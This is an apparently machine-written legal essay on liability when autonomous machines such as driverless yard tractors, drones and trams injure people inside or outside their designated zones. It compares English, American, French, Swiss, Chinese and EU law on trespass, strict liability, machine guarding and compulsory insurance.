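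### Does a detection count as knowledge?

Suppose the tractor in the freight yard has a camera, and its software labels the woman "pedestrian" while she is still 20 metres away. The remote supervisor is looking at another screen, and the tractor does not stop. None of the haulage company's employees knew she was there, which leaves open whether the company itself knew.

Courts do not seem to have settled the question of liability when a machine detects someone but doesn't stop. Good engineering keeps such cases rare. Some driverless metro lines, for instance, have sensors that automatically stop the trains when someone falls onto the track, before any staff know about it.

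The argument that the company did know goes like this:

1. An operator's duty to an intruder begins when it knows facts from which a reasonable person would recognise the danger.
2. A company can know facts through an employee who tells nobody else.
3. The operator uses the camera and software to do the watching that an employee would otherwise do.
4. Therefore, the operator knows what they have registered.

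Lord Diplock's speech supports the first two premises, and the silent employee in *Stout* is a good example of the second. The third can be challenged, because Lord Diplock was describing a worker who learns something, and nobody learns anything merely because a camera stores an image. This objection is weaker for a live classification, because the software has already produced the relevant result and the designer could have connected it to the brakes.

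The opposing argument starts from the same authorities:

1. The duty requires actual knowledge, and what the operator could have discovered with more care is not enough.
2. Only people can know things, so a company knows only what its people know.
3. Until someone looks at it, a sensor reading is just something the operator could have discovered.
4. Therefore, a reading that nobody has looked at creates no duty.

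*Monday* and Lord Diplock both support the first premise. The second is probably true in the ordinary sense of "know", but it leads to a strange result. A fully driverless tractor has no crew to notice anyone, so the duty to stop for an intruder already in view, which even the nineteenth-century railway courts accepted, would almost never apply to it. The tractor could correctly identify the woman and keep reversing, and the company would be better off than if a human driver had done the same. A court is unlikely to accept that, and it doesn't have to where the test is "reason to know", because the company has information from which any reasonable person would infer that she was there.

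The argument that detection is knowledge therefore seems stronger for a live classification. But if the company has a month of unwatched footage showing people crossing the yard every evening, a duty to review it would closely resemble the duty to inspect that Lord Diplock rejected. The case for knowledge is stronger if the software counts the pedestrians and sends a manager a weekly total, even if the manager never opens the report.

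The software might detect the woman but label her a plastic sheet. Lord Diplock's distinction between knowing facts and appreciating danger could be useful here. If the sensor data count as the facts and the label as the appreciation of danger, the wrong label is no excuse whenever a reasonable person with the same data would have recognised a woman. The same reasoning would apply if the software estimated a 40 percent chance that the object was a person but the tractor braked only above 60 percent, because a driver who thought there was a 40 percent chance of someone standing behind the trailer would surely stop.

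An operator is not necessarily liable whenever its machine detects someone. If the software identifies her half a second before the collision and the tractor needs two seconds to stop, the company learns of her too late to prevent the collision. An operator might also cite *Monday* to argue that it could assume she would step aside. That assumption made some sense for a heavy train, but it makes much less for a slow yard tractor that can brake in a few metres, particularly if its software can't distinguish a person walking away from one whose foot is stuck.

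### The operator with no sensors

If detection counts as knowledge, an operator may be able to reduce its liability by detecting less. Suppose two companies have identical yards with equally busy short cuts, but only one fits cameras that identify everyone who comes through. Under *Monday*, that company owes an intruder care as soon as its tractor detects her, while the other owes her almost nothing until an employee sees her. The company with cameras could also improve its legal position by raising the threshold at which its software reports a person.

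Counting only human knowledge doesn't solve this. It gives the company a reason to stop employing people to watch the screens.

*Conley* contains the best answer from the older cases. Judge Bennett said that a railway ordinarily need not look out for trespassers, but it must not deliberately give up its ability to protect any it notices. The railway gave up that ability when it let cars roll through a town in the dark with nobody in control. A company that runs a tractor with no driver and no sensors has arguably done the same. But the argument is weaker against a company that has ordinary cameras and declines to buy better ones. It also conflicts with *Toomey*, where the California court said that a trespasser could not complain that an engine had no headlight.

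An operator without sensors may know more about intruders than it admits, because its employees can notice a worn path or a broken fence. Lord Diplock's inference about the patrolling railway workers would apply to many such operators. It works less well as yards become more automated, because there may be nobody walking round to notice these signs.

Other rules make the operator's knowledge less important. In 1968, California's Supreme Court abandoned the separate categories of visitor and trespasser and applied a single standard of reasonable care (Fievet, 2009, *Breaking the Law and Getting Paid for It*). Under that standard, deciding not to fit sensors could itself be careless. In Europe, once the Machinery Regulation applies, makers of autonomous mobile machinery will have to provide at least one of enclosure and detection.

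The Arkansas lookout law deals with the incentive most directly, because failing to look is itself a ground of liability. In *Chicago, Rock Island & Pacific Railway Company v. Bryant* (1913), the Arkansas Supreme Court held a railway liable under the 1911 act for an injury caused by its failure to fit a proper headlight, which another statute required. The closest modern equivalent would be a missing or inadequate sensor. The court also held that once the evidence suggested a lookout could have prevented the injury, the railway had to prove that it had kept one, which would be difficult for an operator without records.

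Lookout duties cost money, and a railway with hundreds of miles of empty track has a stronger objection to them than a company with one fenced yard. The Arkansas statute may also be hard to apply to driverless trains, because it places the duty on "all persons running trains", and a railway might argue that nobody is running a train with no crew. *Champion* suggests that this argument would fail, since the cars that killed the boy had nobody aboard either.

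## Harm that leaves the zone

If an autonomous tractor escapes from a freight yard and hits a cyclist on a public road, the company can't use the defence it would have against a trespasser. The cyclist also doesn't have to prove that the company knew he was there, because anyone running heavy vehicles beside a public road should expect people to be on it.

In 1866, Justice Blackburn wrote in England that someone who keeps a dangerous thing on his land "must keep it in at his peril", which puts the risk of its escape on the keeper. Justice Paxson used the same phrase in 1876 to put the risk on the person who enters, writing that a man who steps onto a railroad track "does so at his peril".

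Whether something has escaped depends on which boundary counts. Under Blackburn's rule, it is the edge of the defendant's land. The robot that killed Wanda Holbrook crossed into another section of the production line but never left the factory. A driver-assistance system on a road it wasn't designed for has left its zone without breaking through anything, and so has software that gets out of a sandbox, a closed environment meant to confine it.

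### The flooded mine

Around 1860, two Lancashire mill owners, John Rylands and Jehu Horrocks, had a reservoir built near Thomas Fletcher's coal mine. They left the work to an engineer and a contractor, who failed to take proper care over some old mine shafts under the site. When the reservoir was partly full, water broke through the shafts, ran along disused workings and flooded Fletcher's mine.

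Fletcher won, and the House of Lords' *Rylands v Fletcher* confirmed his victory in 1868. The Lords adopted Blackburn's rule, and the Lord Chancellor, Lord Cairns, added the third of these elements:

1. The defendant brought something onto his land for his own purposes and kept it there.
2. It was likely to do harm if it escaped.
3. Keeping it there was a "non-natural" use of the land.
4. It escaped.
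5. The damage was a natural consequence of the escape.

Fletcher did not have to prove carelessness. Blackburn accepted that a defendant could avoid liability if the claimant had caused the escape, and perhaps if an act of God had.

Cairns said that if the water had collected naturally and run downhill, Fletcher would have had no claim, and it would have been up to him to leave or build a barrier. He cited an earlier case in which water seeped from one mine into a lower one and the upper owner owed nothing. In another, the upper owner pumped up extra water, which flowed into his neighbour's mine, and he had to pay even though he had worked carefully. Whoever introduced the danger therefore had the duty to build the barrier.

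For a business that buys its autonomous machines, the most worrying part of *Rylands* may be that hiring an engineer and contractor did not protect the mill owners. They seem to have done nothing careless themselves, but they still had to pay for the flood. On that reasoning, a haulage company could not defend itself by showing that the maker wrote the faulty software. It would have to pay its neighbour and then try to recover the money from the maker.

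### The inspector and the water pipe

The Ministry of Supply drafted a Mrs Read and sent her to inspect a munitions factory. In August 1942 a shell exploded there, killing a man and injuring her. In *Read v. J. Lyons & Co., Ltd* (1946), she argued that a manufacturer of high-explosive shells was strictly liable to people inside the factory as well as those outside, and did not allege negligence. The House of Lords ruled against her because nothing had escaped from the factory.

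Read was authorised to enter, and the shell was no less dangerous because she was close to it. The best defence of the decision comes from a later judge, Lord Hobhouse, who said that the landowner, unlike the neighbours, controls the danger. People who go in can at least find out what is there, and they are often paid to go in. But this is a poor argument against Read, because the government had ordered her to go in and she had no more control over the shells than a neighbour did.

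In *Transco plc v. Stockport Metropolitan Borough Council* (2003), the House of Lords considered a leak from a council's water pipe beneath an 11-storey block of flats. The water soaked an old landfill site and then washed away part of an embankment, leaving 27 metres of a high-pressure gas main without support. The gas company spent £93,681 on repairs and sued the council, although the council had not been careless.

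The company lost. Lord Bingham kept the rule in *Rylands* but limited it to something that creates "an exceptionally high risk of danger or mischief" if it escapes. The defendant's use of the land must also be extraordinary and unusual for that time and place. A pipe supplying 66 flats met neither condition.

The judges also said that the rule does not cover personal injury, because it protects interests in land. Read's case had left the odd possibility that a passer-by hit by a shell fragment outside the gate could have a strict liability claim, even though Read herself had none. With personal injury excluded, neither of them would have a claim under the rule.

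Lord Hoffmann also noted that the rule generally doesn't apply to works that Parliament has authorised, or to escapes caused by vandals or unusual natural events. Counsel could not find a reported claim that had succeeded under the rule since the Second World War. He concluded that judges and writers had spent a great deal of effort on it with very little result. Fordham (2004), in *Surviving Against the Odds*, attributes its decline to the rise of negligence and to judges' unease about strict liability. Australia's High Court had already merged the rule into negligence in 1994.

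Under the exception for vandals, a court in 1913 did not hold a building's occupier strictly liable for a flood after somebody blocked a washbasin and left the tap running. The exception would probably also cover a hacker who drove a remote-controlled tractor through its fence. The neighbours would then have to prove that the company was careless about security.

### Abnormally dangerous activities

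American law has a broader version of the rule. Under section 519 of the Restatement (Second), anyone who carries on an *abnormally dangerous activity* is liable for the harm it causes, even if they took the utmost care. The rule covers personal injury, and the activity can take place on a public road. Liability is limited to the kind of harm that makes the activity abnormally dangerous, so a company that stores explosives isn't strictly liable if a crate falls on someone's foot.

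Section 520 tells courts to weigh six factors:

- how likely the activity is to cause harm;
- how serious the harm is likely to be;
- whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk;
- how common the activity is;
- whether it suits the place;
- whether its danger outweighs its value to the community.

Blasting is the standard example of an activity that carries strict liability. In *Siegler v. Kuhlman* (1972), the Washington Supreme Court also applied strict liability to hauling gasoline, after a trailer full of it broke loose from a truck, went through a chain-link fence and landed on the road below. The gasoline caught fire and killed a 17-year-old driver. The accident closely resembles the one at the freight yard, but the court based its reasoning on the gasoline. If the trailer had been empty, the case would probably have been about negligence.

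One can reasonably argue that running an autonomous machine is abnormally dangerous. Few businesses do it yet, and reasonable care may not eliminate the risk, because some software errors will remain after any sensible amount of testing, like the missed condition of sunlight in Smith and Neznamov's example. Strict liability would also spare an injured cyclist from having to explain what went wrong inside the software.

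Ordinary cars kill people even when everyone has been reasonably careful, yet most states apply negligence rules to them. The important factor is how much risk remains despite that care, and for a slow tractor in a freight yard it is probably not much. A freight yard is also a suitable place for one. If driverless tractors turn out to have fewer accidents than human drivers, it would be perverse to call them abnormally dangerous because they have no driver. If liability depended on how uncommon the tractors are, the first company to use them might face strict liability and the thousandth might not, although by then the machines would be injuring more people.

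The case against strict liability seems stronger for an ordinary autonomous machine. A tractor hauling explosives would be different, but the reason would be its cargo, as it was in *Siegler*.

### Keeping people out and keeping things in

A guard that stops people from reaching a machine may not stop what comes out of it. In *Nicholls v. F. Austin (Leyton), Limited* (1946), a piece of wood flew out of a circular saw and injured the woman feeding it. The saw had the guard that the woodworking regulations required. The House of Lords held that the employer had complied with section 14 of the Factories Act because, in Lord Simonds's view, a factory fence is there to keep the worker out, "not to keep the machine or its product in".

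The Act allowed an automatic device in place of a fixed guard, provided it kept the operator from touching the dangerous part. Such a device would not stop flying wood, so they inferred that the whole section was about preventing contact.

In *Carroll v Andrew Barclay & Sons* (1948), a driving belt broke, lashed over a five-foot fence and struck a worker, who also lost the case. The Lords reasoned that any machine can break. If employers had to fence against breakage, hardly any unfenced machine could count as safe, and the Act's exemption for safe machinery would have very little effect.

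This is a good reason not to require protection against every possible breakage, but it doesn't justify leaving workers unprotected against breakages an employer can foresee. In 1961, in the case of a worker whose drill bit had shattered into his eye, the Lords held that it made no difference whether the breakage was foreseeable. The next year they ruled against a lathe worker named Sparrow, whose scraper had caught on the lathe's revolving jaws, flinging his hand against another part of the machine. He recovered nothing because only the tool had touched the jaws. In the Court of Appeal's earlier decision, *Sparrow v Fairey Aviation Company Ltd* (1961), one judge had said it would be strange if secure fencing didn't protect workers doing their normal tasks with their normal tools.

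Under the older law, which was more favourable to injured workers, a weaver struck by a flying shuttle won damages in 1897. In a 1963 debate recorded in Hansard, a peer told Parliament that flying objects had caused 2,500 of the 190,000 accidents recorded in 1960.

Governments preferred to deal with ejected parts and materials machine by machine. In 1948 an MP proposed requiring guards against them on every machine, but withdrew the proposal after the Attorney General replied that it could make some machines impossible to use (Hansard 1948). Seven years later, in Frost's case, the Lords accepted that the duty to guard against contact could have that same effect. According to Hansard's *Protection of Workmen*, ministers were still promising regulations in 1961 and could not give a date. Britain's 1998 work equipment regulations finally cover ejected objects, in a separate provision from the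 one on access to dangerous parts.

An American court faced the same issue after a death at the Loren Cook Company, which made air-circulating equipment. In May 2009, a 12-pound metal disc nearly three feet across broke free from a lathe at 50 to 70 miles per hour and hit its operator in the head. OSHA imposed $490,000 in penalties for seven violations of 1910.212(a)(1), the general machine-guarding rule. An administrative law judge cancelled them after a 20-day hearing. In *Perez v. Loren Cook Co* (2014), a divided Eighth Circuit panel sided with the government, but the full court reheard the case and ruled for the company, eight votes to four.

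The rule's examples of hazards include rotating parts, flying chips and sparks. Judge Shepherd, writing for the majority in the Eighth Circuit's *Perez v. Loren Cook Company* (2015), divided them into dangers from touching the machine and by-products of its normal operation, and held that a thrown disc was neither. The rule's examples of guards, such as two-hand controls, are meant to "prevent ingress" and would do little to stop a heavy disc. He also thought the penalties were an unfair surprise, because another appeals court had rejected the government's reading in 1982 and the government had not issued a similar citation since.

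Judge Melloy, dissenting, pointed out that the rule covers hazards "such as" those "created by" rotating parts, and that a rotating part can throw things. He asked how large a flying chip has to be before the rule stops applying to it. The facts also supported his argument. About two weeks before the death, another piece had narrowly missed a worker 20 feet away. The company had guards on its large lathes but had removed them from the small ones. After the death, one worker put his guard back, and a supervisor took it off again.

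Melloy's reading of the rule is more convincing. Shepherd had a fair point about surprise, but Melloy would have addressed it by reconsidering the penalty. The decision doesn't leave employers free to let machines throw things at people. The 1982 court found that the employer in that case had violated a separate general duty to remove serious hazards.

Many of the devices that replace fences also work in only one direction. A light curtain stops a machine when a person reaches in, but a broken part can fly through the beams. A boundary in the tractor's software may keep it inside the yard but won't keep anyone out. A chain-link fence that stops a pedestrian won't stop a loaded trailer, so a company that has fenced its yard against trespassers may have done nothing to keep its vehicles in.

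### A tractor and a drone

If the tractor rolls through the fence in England, the cyclist cannot claim under the rule in *Rylands*, because his claim is for personal injury. The owner of the neighbouring warehouse, whose wall the tractor knocked down, has a somewhat stronger claim, because the haulage company brought the tractor onto its land for its own purposes and the tractor escaped. It is arguable whether the tractor was exceptionally dangerous. Under Bingham's test, that depends on how bad an escape would be, "however unlikely", so the company's good safety record would not help it on this point.

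The owner would probably lose on the last condition, because moving trailers is an ordinary use of a freight yard. Running the tractor without a driver might count as unusual today, but that argument will weaken as more yards do it. Hoffmann also suggested asking whether the claimant could reasonably be expected to have insured against the damage, and most warehouse owners insure their buildings.

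Both claimants would therefore rely mainly on negligence, and they have a fairly good case. As Hoffmann noted, when neither nature nor a third party caused an escape, the escape usually suggests carelessness. Tractors don't normally go through fences if their brakes are maintained and their software boundary is set properly. The company might answer that it did both and that the fault was a hidden defect. The cyclist could then claim against the maker.

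Suppose an aviation authority closes a block of airspace so that a quarry company can survey the area by drone. A gust carries the drone out of the block, and it falls through the roof of a greenhouse. *Rylands* is a poor fit for this case because the zone and the company's land have different boundaries. If the closed airspace extends over a neighbour's field, the drone can leave the company's land without leaving its zone. An exceptional gust might also count as an act of God.

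Under British law, these questions are largely unnecessary for damage on the ground. The Civil Aviation Act 1982 makes an aircraft's owner pay for injury or damage it causes on the ground, without proof of negligence, unless the victim's own negligence contributed. The greenhouse owner can therefore claim whether the drone was inside or outside its zone. This is sensible because closing airspace keeps out other aircraft but doesn't remove the people underneath. American law is less favourable to victims, because many courts require proof of negligence even though the Restatement (Second) supports strict liability for ground damage.

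The edge of the zone matters much more if the drone hits a light aircraft. If they collide inside the closed airspace, the pilot is an intruder, and the quarry company would blame the pilot for ignoring the closure. If they collide a few hundred metres outside it, the pilot has a right to be there and no reason to expect a drone, so the company would have to explain why it let the drone drift out.

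## Compensation that depends on who may use the track or lane

Frost, Sheehan and Herrington differ in the machine, the period and the law as well as in the boundary, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the boundary itself. French tram cases come closer to a controlled comparison. A tram may share a street with pedestrians and then, a few metres further on, run on its own track. The vehicle, the driver and the likely injuries stay the same, but the compensation rule changes.

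### What a pedestrian recovers in France

France's *Loi du 5 juillet 1985* (1985), known as the Badinter law, compensates victims of traffic accidents involving a motor vehicle. It excludes railways, and trams running on their own tracks. As Brochu (2026) explains in *Compte rendu du colloque annuel du Master II Droit des assurances*, a report on a conference for the law's fortieth anniversary, the vehicle only has to have been involved, whether actively or passively. The insurer must make the victim an offer, and owes penalty interest if the offer is late or too low.

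A pedestrian, cyclist or passenger is fully compensated for personal injury unless their own *inexcusable fault* was the sole cause of the accident. People who are under 16 or over 70, or who have a disability rated at 80 percent or more, lose their compensation only if they deliberately sought the harm. Drivers have much less protection, because an ordinary fault can reduce or eliminate their compensation.

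The law doesn't define inexcusable fault. Bigot (2019) recounts in *L'introuvable faute inexcusable du cycliste* that insurers pressed for a broad definition, but the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, refused. In judgments on 20 July 1987, it limited the term to a deliberate, exceptionally serious fault that exposes the person who commits it, without good reason, to a danger they should have been aware of. Running into the road from behind a stationary van didn't qualify, nor did crossing while the lights were green for cars.

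In 1995 the full court confirmed this definition in a fairly extreme case. A drunk pedestrian in dark clothes had stood in the middle of an unlit road outside town on a rainy night, hoping to stop a car for a lift. A coach had nearly hit him there shortly before. The court held that his conduct was not inexcusable.

Bigot observes, however, that the court more readily finds an inexcusable fault when the victim has crossed an obstacle to reach the road. On the same day in 1987, it ruled against a pedestrian who had climbed over a low wall between two carriageways at night instead of using a crossing some distance away. A person who climbs a barrier can therefore lose all compensation, even though victims can recover it despite almost any other carelessness.

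Where the Badinter law doesn't apply, the victim must rely on the general rule in article 1242 of the Civil Code (formerly article 1384). This rule presumes that the keeper of a thing, meaning whoever has its use, direction and control, is liable for the harm it does. Keepers can't escape liability by proving that they were careful. But the victim's fault reduces the award, and eliminates it if the keeper could neither foresee nor avoid what the victim did. A tram operator is therefore usually liable to some extent on either kind of track, and the dispute is about how much the victim's own carelessness should reduce the award.

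### Four tram accidents

In the Cour de cassation's *2ème chambre civile 18 octobre 1995 n° 93-19.146* (1995), a tram hit a man crossing a street on foot. The rails ran in the roadway, in a lane reserved for trams between the pavement kerb and a continuous white line, neither of which would have stopped anyone from walking onto the rails. The man argued that the tram could not have a track of its own there because the street was open to public traffic. The court rejected this argument, so the general rule applied and he recovered only a quarter of his loss.

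In January 2002, a fire engine on its way to a fire went through a red light at a junction in Strasbourg and cut across the path of a tram. The collision badly injured the fire engine's driver. The firefighters' mutual insurer, which had paid him benefits, sued the tram company to recover the money. An appeal court rejected the claim, finding that the company could neither have foreseen nor avoided the driver's manoeuvre.

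In *Applicabilité de la loi de 1985* (2011), the Cour de cassation held that a tram crossing a junction open to other road users is not on a track of its own, so the Badinter law of 1985 applies. The court raised this point itself, as nobody had argued it, and overturned the decision. Gallmeister notes in a commentary published with the ruling that this ended an odd imbalance. Under a 1997 decision, a tram operator could use the law against a motorist after a collision at a junction, but the motorist could not use it against the operator. The fire engine's driver gained less from the change than a pedestrian would have, because his fault in passing the red light could still reduce or eliminate his compensation.

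The closest comparison is the Cour de cassation's *Deuxième chambre civile — 5 mars 2020* (2020). On the evening of 24 December 2012, a tram hit two young women who were talking as they walked across the tracks in the Bordeaux area. A witness's account and a bent metal post showed that it hit them just past a pedestrian crossing. At that spot, a slightly raised kerb separated the rails from the road, and a central strip with posts ran between the two tracks. Barriers on either side of the crossing were meant to keep pedestrians from leaving it.

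One of the women argued that a track with a crossing and a road junction on it could not be the tram's own. The court considered only the place where the tram had hit her and held that the Badinter law did not apply.

That left the general rule. The lower courts found no fault in the driver's handling of the tram. It was travelling at 35 kilometres per hour with its lights on, and although a waiting car's headlights had dazzled him, he sounded the gong and the horn and braked hard. The courts awarded the woman only a quarter of her loss because she had not looked before crossing. She received that much because the company could have foreseen that someone would cross there, next to a pedestrian crossing at a busy hour. American courts used similar reasoning about habitual paths across railways, but they used it to decide whether the railway company owed any care at all.

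If the tram had hit her on the crossing, she would almost certainly have recovered everything, even though she would have been just as careless, because the court doesn't treat crossing without looking as inexcusable. On a loss of €200,000, being hit a few metres away in the excluded zone, near the bent post, would have reduced her compensation and the operator's liability by €150,000.

The Cour de cassation's *Deuxième chambre civile — 21 décembre 2023* (2023) concerns a 15-year-old boy who, in June 2011, lost his balance on a pavement, swerved onto the tram track beside it and hit a passing tram. The street had two tram tracks and one lane for other vehicles, all at the same level and with no markings on the ground. Bollards and barriers alternated along the edge of the pavement, but there was no barrier where he fell, and the kerb was too low to mark where the track began.

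The operator argued that the track was reserved for trams and that the law does not require an impassable barrier. The court held that the track was not the tram's own because nothing isolated it from the pavement at the point of impact, though it did not say that an impassable barrier was required. The Badinter law therefore applied, and the boy kept his full award of €240,618.75. He may eventually have received more, because the court also ruled that the appeal judges should have considered his claim for lost future earnings.

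The law firm NMCG (2024), in *The Badinter law and a tramway's dedicated lane*, derives three conditions from the recent rulings: only trams may use the track, something must mark it off, and the impact must happen on that part of it. These conditions fit the 2020 and 2023 cases, but the 1995 case is harder to reconcile with them because a pavement counted as a boundary then but not in 2023. The white line might explain the difference, but it was on the opposite side of the track from the pavement, so it would have done little to mark the track for a person stepping off the kerb. The simplest explanation is that the court has become more demanding, though it hasn't said so.

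The French rule treats barriers differently from factory law and railway law. A tram operator doesn't break the 1985 law by leaving a gap in its barriers, but if someone is hurt at the gap, the operator faces heavier liability than it would have behind a barrier. This gives operators a reason to close gaps. The weakness is that lighter liability for the operator leaves the injured pedestrian to bear more of the loss. In 1995 the court applied the lighter liability because of a painted line, which probably did little to prevent the accident.

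### The attempts to end the exclusion

In September 2023, four members of the National Assembly introduced a bill to remove trams from the exclusion. In *Proposition de loi pour une meilleure indemnisation des victimes d'accidents*, Daubié, Lecamp and colleagues (2023) complained that the idea of a tram's "own" track had led to a lot of litigation. They also quoted the law professor Patrice Jourdain, who considers it more or less arbitrary to treat people hit by trains, trams, buses and trolleybuses differently. For instance, no lighter liability rule applies to a bus in a bus lane, even if the lane is clearly reserved.

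The bill would have left trains out. As Bigot (2020) notes in *Le dernier combat pour la distinction voie propre/voie partagée*, the French courts treat a train as running on its own track even at a level crossing, where the public is entitled to cross. American courts required more care from railway companies at crossings, but in France a pedestrian is better protected from a tram at a junction than from a train at a level crossing. The bill's sponsors said that European rules on railway liability kept them from including trains. Those rules mainly concern passengers, so they are a weak reason for excluding pedestrians.

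The Assembly referred the bill to its law committee, and it seems to have gone no further before the Assembly was dissolved in June 2024. Earlier attempts had failed too. In 2005, a commission on reforming the Civil Code proposed covering trams, and according to a bill in the Sénat, the Cour de cassation supported the change in its annual report that year. The National Assembly voted in 2010 to include both trams and trains, and a 2017 government draft would have done the same. Brochu's account of the law, from March 2026, lists none of these changes as enacted.

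In *Extension de la loi Badinter* (2010), UTP, the transport operators' trade association, opposed the change. It said that operators would become liable whatever the victim had done. It argued that trams can't leave their rails, have priority over other traffic and follow strict safety rules, so accidents generally result from the victim's fault. It also expected insurance premiums to rise sharply, leaving less money for new lines.

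The argument about fault is not very persuasive. The Badinter law is meant to compensate careless pedestrians too, and it already applies on shared streets, where trams cannot swerve either. UTP also described the existing rule as liability for proven fault, but the operator in the 2020 case had to pay a quarter of the woman's loss even though the courts found nothing wrong with the driving. The argument about insurance is stronger, although UTP gave no estimate of the cost.

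Insurance also seems to explain the origin of the exclusion. Daubié and colleagues explain that its supporters justified it by the scope of compulsory motor insurance. The definition quoted in *Les évolutions marquantes en assurance automobile (2020-25)* (Cayol, 2025) covers motor vehicles that can travel on the ground without being tied to a railway. On this account, the exclusion was originally based on the rails, and the courts' close attention to kerbs and barriers came later.

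Brochu reports that French courts have applied the Badinter law in car parks, in fields and even on private premises, and have counted a forklift and a ride-on mower as motor vehicles. An autonomous tractor in a fenced freight yard in France would therefore probably fall under the law, since it has no rails. The woman who cut through the open gate would recover full compensation unless her fault was inexcusable, and it would be hard to call it that when she didn't climb anything.

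The lack of a driver would not defeat her claim, because the vehicle's keeper can also be liable. In 2006 the Cour de cassation held that a woman was still the keeper of her car when it moved with nobody driving and injured her after she had got out to go to her garage. The haulage company is the obvious keeper of its tractor, unless the maker has kept so much control over the software that the company no longer directs the machine. A barrier would therefore subject a French tram operator to a lighter liability rule, but it would hardly help the haulage company except against someone who climbed over it.

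### Switzerland: strict liability and a distracted pedestrian

Swiss law makes a railway strictly liable whether or not the track is shared. Under article 40b of the Railway Act, the operator must pay compensation if the characteristic risks of running a railway kill or injure someone or damage property. Article 40c releases the operator if the main cause of the harm was something it is not responsible for, such as the victim's gross fault.

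LawInside's *La faute grave du piéton distrait par son portable lors d'un accident* summarises the leading recent case. A person standing at a tram stop near home, facing away from an approaching tram, suddenly stepped onto the rails while looking at a phone. The tram seriously injured them. The weather and visibility were good, and the line was straight.

The Zurich district court held the municipality liable in principle. It reasoned that an operator should now expect people to walk into the road looking at their phones, so such carelessness should reduce the compensation but not remove it. The cantonal court rejected the municipality's appeal. In May 2022 the Federal Supreme Court reversed the decision and held that the victim was entitled to no compensation.

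The court noted that trams generally have priority over pedestrians in Switzerland, even on pedestrian crossings. The victim knew the place and had stepped out without checking. The court did not accept that a dangerous habit is less serious when many people share it, and it found that the municipality had no obligation to make the stop safer.

The last point is the hardest to accept. A tram stop is a shared space where the operator invites people to stand within a step or two of the rails, knowing that many will be looking at their phones. The district court's solution would have preserved an incentive to improve the stop while still making the victim bear part of the loss. But it is not obvious what the municipality should have done, since passengers have to be able to reach the tram.

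Under French law, the same person would probably have recovered full compensation on a shared track, and might have recovered about a quarter on a track reserved for trams, as the woman near Bordeaux did. In Switzerland the person received nothing, although liability there is strict. The victim's compensation therefore depends at least as much on the defences as on whether the basic rule is strict. Strict liability with a defence of gross fault can leave a pedestrian in a shared space worse off than the general French rule leaves one on a reserved track.

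### China: the manager has to prove the fence

China's Civil Code, in force since January 2021, deals with unauthorised entry directly. Article 1240 of the National People's Congress' *Book of Tort Liability of Civil Code of China* (2020) makes the operator of high-speed rail transport strictly liable unless it proves that the victim intended the harm or that *force majeure*, an overwhelming outside event, caused it. A court may reduce the operator's liability if the victim was grossly negligent. Under that rule alone, the Swiss pedestrian would probably have recovered some compensation if a city tram counts as high-speed rail, which is doubtful.

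Article 1243 covers people who enter an area of highly dangerous activity without permission and are hurt there. A court may reduce the liability of the area's manager or remove it altogether, but only if the manager proves two things:

1. it had taken sufficient safety measures;
2. it had given adequate warning.

This rule combines the two views of the fence. The manager has to show that it did what factory law would require before it can use the intruder's entry as a defence. A nineteenth-century American railway could use that defence even without a fence. A manager that offers no evidence about its fence, like the British Railways Board after the Mitcham accident, has no defence under article 1243.

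The article does not specify how a court should decide whether the measures were "sufficient", and the outcome can depend on this. If the court infers from the accident that they were insufficient, the defence will never succeed, because every intruder got past them. If the court instead asks whether the measures would have stopped an ordinary adult, then a small child or a man with dementia might recover nothing after opening a gate that an ordinary adult would have left alone.

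The rule also gives permission more weight than carelessness. A grossly negligent passenger on a platform receives less compensation, while an intruder who is only slightly careless may receive none if the fence was good. One can defend this because a manager who has built a proper fence and put up clear signs can do little else to protect strangers, but this defence is weaker when the machine can detect people and stop.

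The main obstacle to applying these provisions to the freight yard is their scope. Article 1240 lists work high above the ground, high voltage, underground excavation and high-speed rail. Article 1236 imposes strict liability for ultra-hazardous activities in general, but a slow yard tractor is unlikely to qualify, for much the same reasons that it would probably not count as abnormally dangerous in the United States.

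### Insurance behind the gate

A right to compensation is worth little if the operator can't pay, so European Union law makes motor insurance compulsory. For a long time it was unclear whether this obligation applied on private land. In 2007 a tractor reversing with a trailer in a Slovenian farmyard knocked a man named Vnuk off a ladder. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in his case in 2014 that compulsory motor insurance could cover such an accident.

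The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2021/2118* (2021) makes this principle law. Insurance must cover any use of a vehicle that is consistent with its function as a means of transport at the time of the accident, on any terrain, whether the vehicle is moving or stationary. It need not cover a tractor that is only powering other equipment. The rule applies to non-rail vehicles that can exceed 25 kilometres per hour, or that weigh more than 25 kilograms and can exceed 14 kilometres per hour. An autonomous tractor moving trailers around a depot does much the same job as the tractor in *Vnuk*, and all but the slowest models would qualify.

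The insurance covers only liability that the operator already has under a country's law. If the operator owes an intruder nothing, as in the American railway cases, the insurer pays nothing. But in a country with a rule like France's, compulsory insurance gives the woman in the yard a solvent company to claim from. The minimum cover for personal injury, as set in 2021, is €1.3 million per victim or €6.45 million per accident.

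Member states may exempt vehicles used only in areas with restricted access from compulsory insurance. The directive's recitals give the example of parts of ports and airports that unauthorised people should not enter. A state that uses this option must treat the exempt vehicles like uninsured ones, so its guarantee fund, which compensates people hit by uninsured drivers, must also compensate the victims of exempt vehicles. The fund can't require victims to prove first that the operator is unable or unwilling to pay.

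Under a separate option, a state may waive compulsory insurance for vehicles that it has not admitted to public roads. If it does, it may also withdraw the guarantee fund for harm they cause in areas closed to the public, whether the restriction is legal or physical. If an uninsured operator in such an area goes bankrupt, a person with a valid claim against it may collect nothing.

This option has some merit, because motorists may reasonably object to paying, through their premiums, for a fund that covers accidents on private industrial sites, and many businesses carry other liability insurance. But the directive does not make such insurance a condition of withdrawing the fund. Its exemption for motor racing is stricter and applies only if the organiser or someone else has arranged alternative cover for spectators and other third parties.

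Whether a state may withdraw the guarantee fund depends on where the harm occurs as well as where the vehicle normally works. Suppose a state has withdrawn the fund for yard tractors that are not allowed on public roads, and an uninsured tractor hits the woman inside the depot. She would have to rely on the haulage company's own money or any other insurance it had bought. If the same tractor broke through the fence and hit the cyclist on the road, the fund would have to compensate him.

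## Automated vehicles: permission to drive tied to place

Regulators usually approve an automated driving system for particular roads and conditions. The owner can still drive the car anywhere by hand, but the car may drive itself only where the approval allows. Unlike factory fences and railway trespass laws, which keep people away from machines, these approvals limit self-driving to places where the maker has shown that it is safe.

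### The operational design domain

A system's operational design domain can include limits on geography, weather, time of day and the kinds of traffic on the road, according to BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023). ASAM, which develops standards for testing vehicles, gives the examples of a slow shuttle and a motorway system. The shuttle's domain might be fixed city routes with pedestrians and cyclists, while the motorway system might be limited to four-lane divided motorways in dry conditions.

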